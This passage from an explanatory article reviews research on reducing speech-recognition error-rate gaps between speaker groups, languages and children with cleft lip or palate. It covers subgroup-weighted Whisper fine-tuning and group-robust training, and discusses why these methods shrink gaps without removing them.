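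The error rate for Portuguese, which had the least data, fell from 18.9% to 17.7%, and the rate for Spanish, the best-served language, fell from 4.6% to 4.3%. The absolute gap between them shrank from 14.3 to 13.4 points, but the relative gap stayed at about 310%. This pattern is common when a method helps all speakers to a similar degree, and this method didn't target languages.

### Finding the groups automatically

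All the methods that use group labels depend on having the right groups. Amazon's ZIP codes were a poor substitute, so Dheram and colleagues also sorted speakers into 50 clusters by the sound of their voices. They took the 10% of clusters in which the recogniser was least confident. On the same older recogniser, this cohort's WER was 65% higher than everyone else's, while the ZIP-code cohort's was 42% higher. The voice-based cohort was also more than ten times as large. Dheram and colleagues didn't test whether extra training on it would narrow the gap. Lin and colleagues note that such clusters can replace missing labels in Group DRO, but developers can't tell from a cluster whose speech to collect.

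Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models*, search for groups that people can describe, such as women who speak fast. Their program tries combinations of recorded traits, including gender, speaking rate and length of recording, and keeps those that cover at least 3% of the data. For each one it calculates the divergence:

divergence = subgroup's WER − overall WER

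After each pass through the training data, every recording gets a weight equal to the largest divergence, positive or negative, of any subgroup it belongs to. The training loss is 70% ordinary loss and 30% weighted loss.

The researchers fine-tuned Whisper base on LibriSpeech audiobooks, mostly with a fifth of the training data held back. The gaps in this table are the differences between the worst subgroup's WER and the overall WER.

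| Training | WER, overall | WER, worst subgroup | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 80% of data | 8.05% | 34.16% | 26.11 | 324% |
| Ordinary, all data | 6.31% | 21.02% | 14.71 | 233% |
| Random recordings emphasised, 80% of data | 6.74% | 24.25% | 17.51 | 260% |
| Weighted by divergence, 80% of data | 5.71% | 14.83% | 9.12 | 160% |

This is the best result for any targeted method on a single language. Both gaps narrowed a lot, overall accuracy improved, and the method beat ordinary training on the full dataset. The figures are averages of three runs, with little variation between them.

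About half of the narrowing also appeared when the researchers emphasised recordings chosen at random, so that part can't come from finding the right subgroups. The worst subgroup may also be defined more by the recordings than by the speakers. If it consists of very short clips, for example, the method has made Whisper better at short clips, and the gap between women and men could be as wide as before. Koudounas and colleagues don't report gaps for gender alone on LibriSpeech.

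### A different pattern or a smaller gap?

Even the successful methods leave error rates far from equal. At Amazon, the worse-served cohort's WER would have had to fall by 36% to match the other cohort's original rate, and the best method lowered it by 10%. The error rate for Cantonese would have had to fall by 92% to match the rate for Italian, and it fell by 47%. Bartelds and colleagues say their method reduces disparities but does not eliminate them.

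The order of the groups seldom changes either. In four of CTC-DRO's 14 settings, a different language ended up with the highest error rate, but this didn't always mean that both languages had improved. In one setting, Korean's CER fell from 34.2% to 27.6% while Khmer's stayed at 31.3%, which made Khmer's the highest.

In *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning*, Bhattacharjee, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach for children with a cleft lip or palate. Each training step adapts a temporary copy of Whisper to typical speech, then tests the copy on a mixture of typical and affected speech and uses the resulting gradient to update the original. The best English version had a WER of 4.40% for typical speech and 52.07% for severely affected speech, a gap of 47.7 points, or 1,083% of the typical-speech WER. Its training mixture left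 out severely affected speech, but a Kannada version that included it had a wider gap, of 55.0 points, or 2,219%.

Contrastive and adversarial training, which try to make the encoder represent different voices alike, have not removed the gaps either. So far, targeted training has changed the size of the gap more than the pattern. Comparison with the celebrity photos suggests why. The network in that case had learned a misleading shortcut, but the features it needed were as visible in men's photos as in women's, so most of the errors disappeared once training penalised the shortcut. Reweighting groups can't do the same for a speaker whose sounds the encoder represents less consistently, because it changes how much those recordings count but not how much information the encoder can get from them.
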